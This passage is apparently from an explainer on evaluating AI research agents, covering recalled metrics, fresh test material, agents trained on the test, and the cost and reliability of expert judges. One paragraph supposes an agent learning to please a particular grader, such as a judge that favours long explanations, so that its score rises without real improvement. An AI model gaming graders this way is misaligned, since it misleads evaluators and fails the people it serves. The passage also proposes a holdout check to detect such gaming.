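An agent may also remember a published metric for the task. This isn't cheating, since human researchers know the literature too, but it makes it hard to tell whether the agent used judgement or recall. The evaluator can change the task so that the familiar metric no longer fits. For example, if the hospital wanted summaries for patients to read, similarity to a doctor's discharge summary would be an even worse proxy than before.

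New material also helps. Huang and Xiao used a roguelike that its creator had never published. Scientist World draws on papers from January 2025 to March 2026. Newer models may have seen some of these in training, and could then remember a paper's method even if it was removed from the agent's files.

Developers may also train agents on the test. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to propose research ideas, using records and results from their own tasks, and had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the ideas on ten papers left out of the training. The median score rose from 41 to 106. A score of about 100 is typical of the leading models they used as a reference. They rewarded only measured results, not the opinions of AI judges.

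The same approach could teach agents to build better metrics, or only to anticipate a particular grader. An agent might learn that the hidden data usually resembles the training data, or that a certain judge gives higher scores to long explanations. Its score would rise, but it would be no better at helping the hospital. To detect this, evaluators can hold out some tasks that use a different kind of grader. If the agent improves only on tasks with the familiar kind, it has probably learned what that kind of grader rewards.

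### The cost of expert judges

Targets like the hospital's need expert judges, who are expensive and, as the trials without a metric showed, often disagree. Averaging several experts makes their verdicts more consistent. If the scores of any two experts have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k experts is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, averaging the scores of four experts raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. If each expert spends two hours on each of 30 submissions, the scoring takes 240 hours, and the evaluator has to repeat it for each new agent. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference all the experts share, such as a liking for their own field's usual methods.

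Ranking prepared solutions avoids the repeated expense, because one set of expert scores can be reused for every agent. An evaluator with a small budget could start with this test, then pay experts to judge new solutions only for the agents whose metrics rank the prepared ones well.
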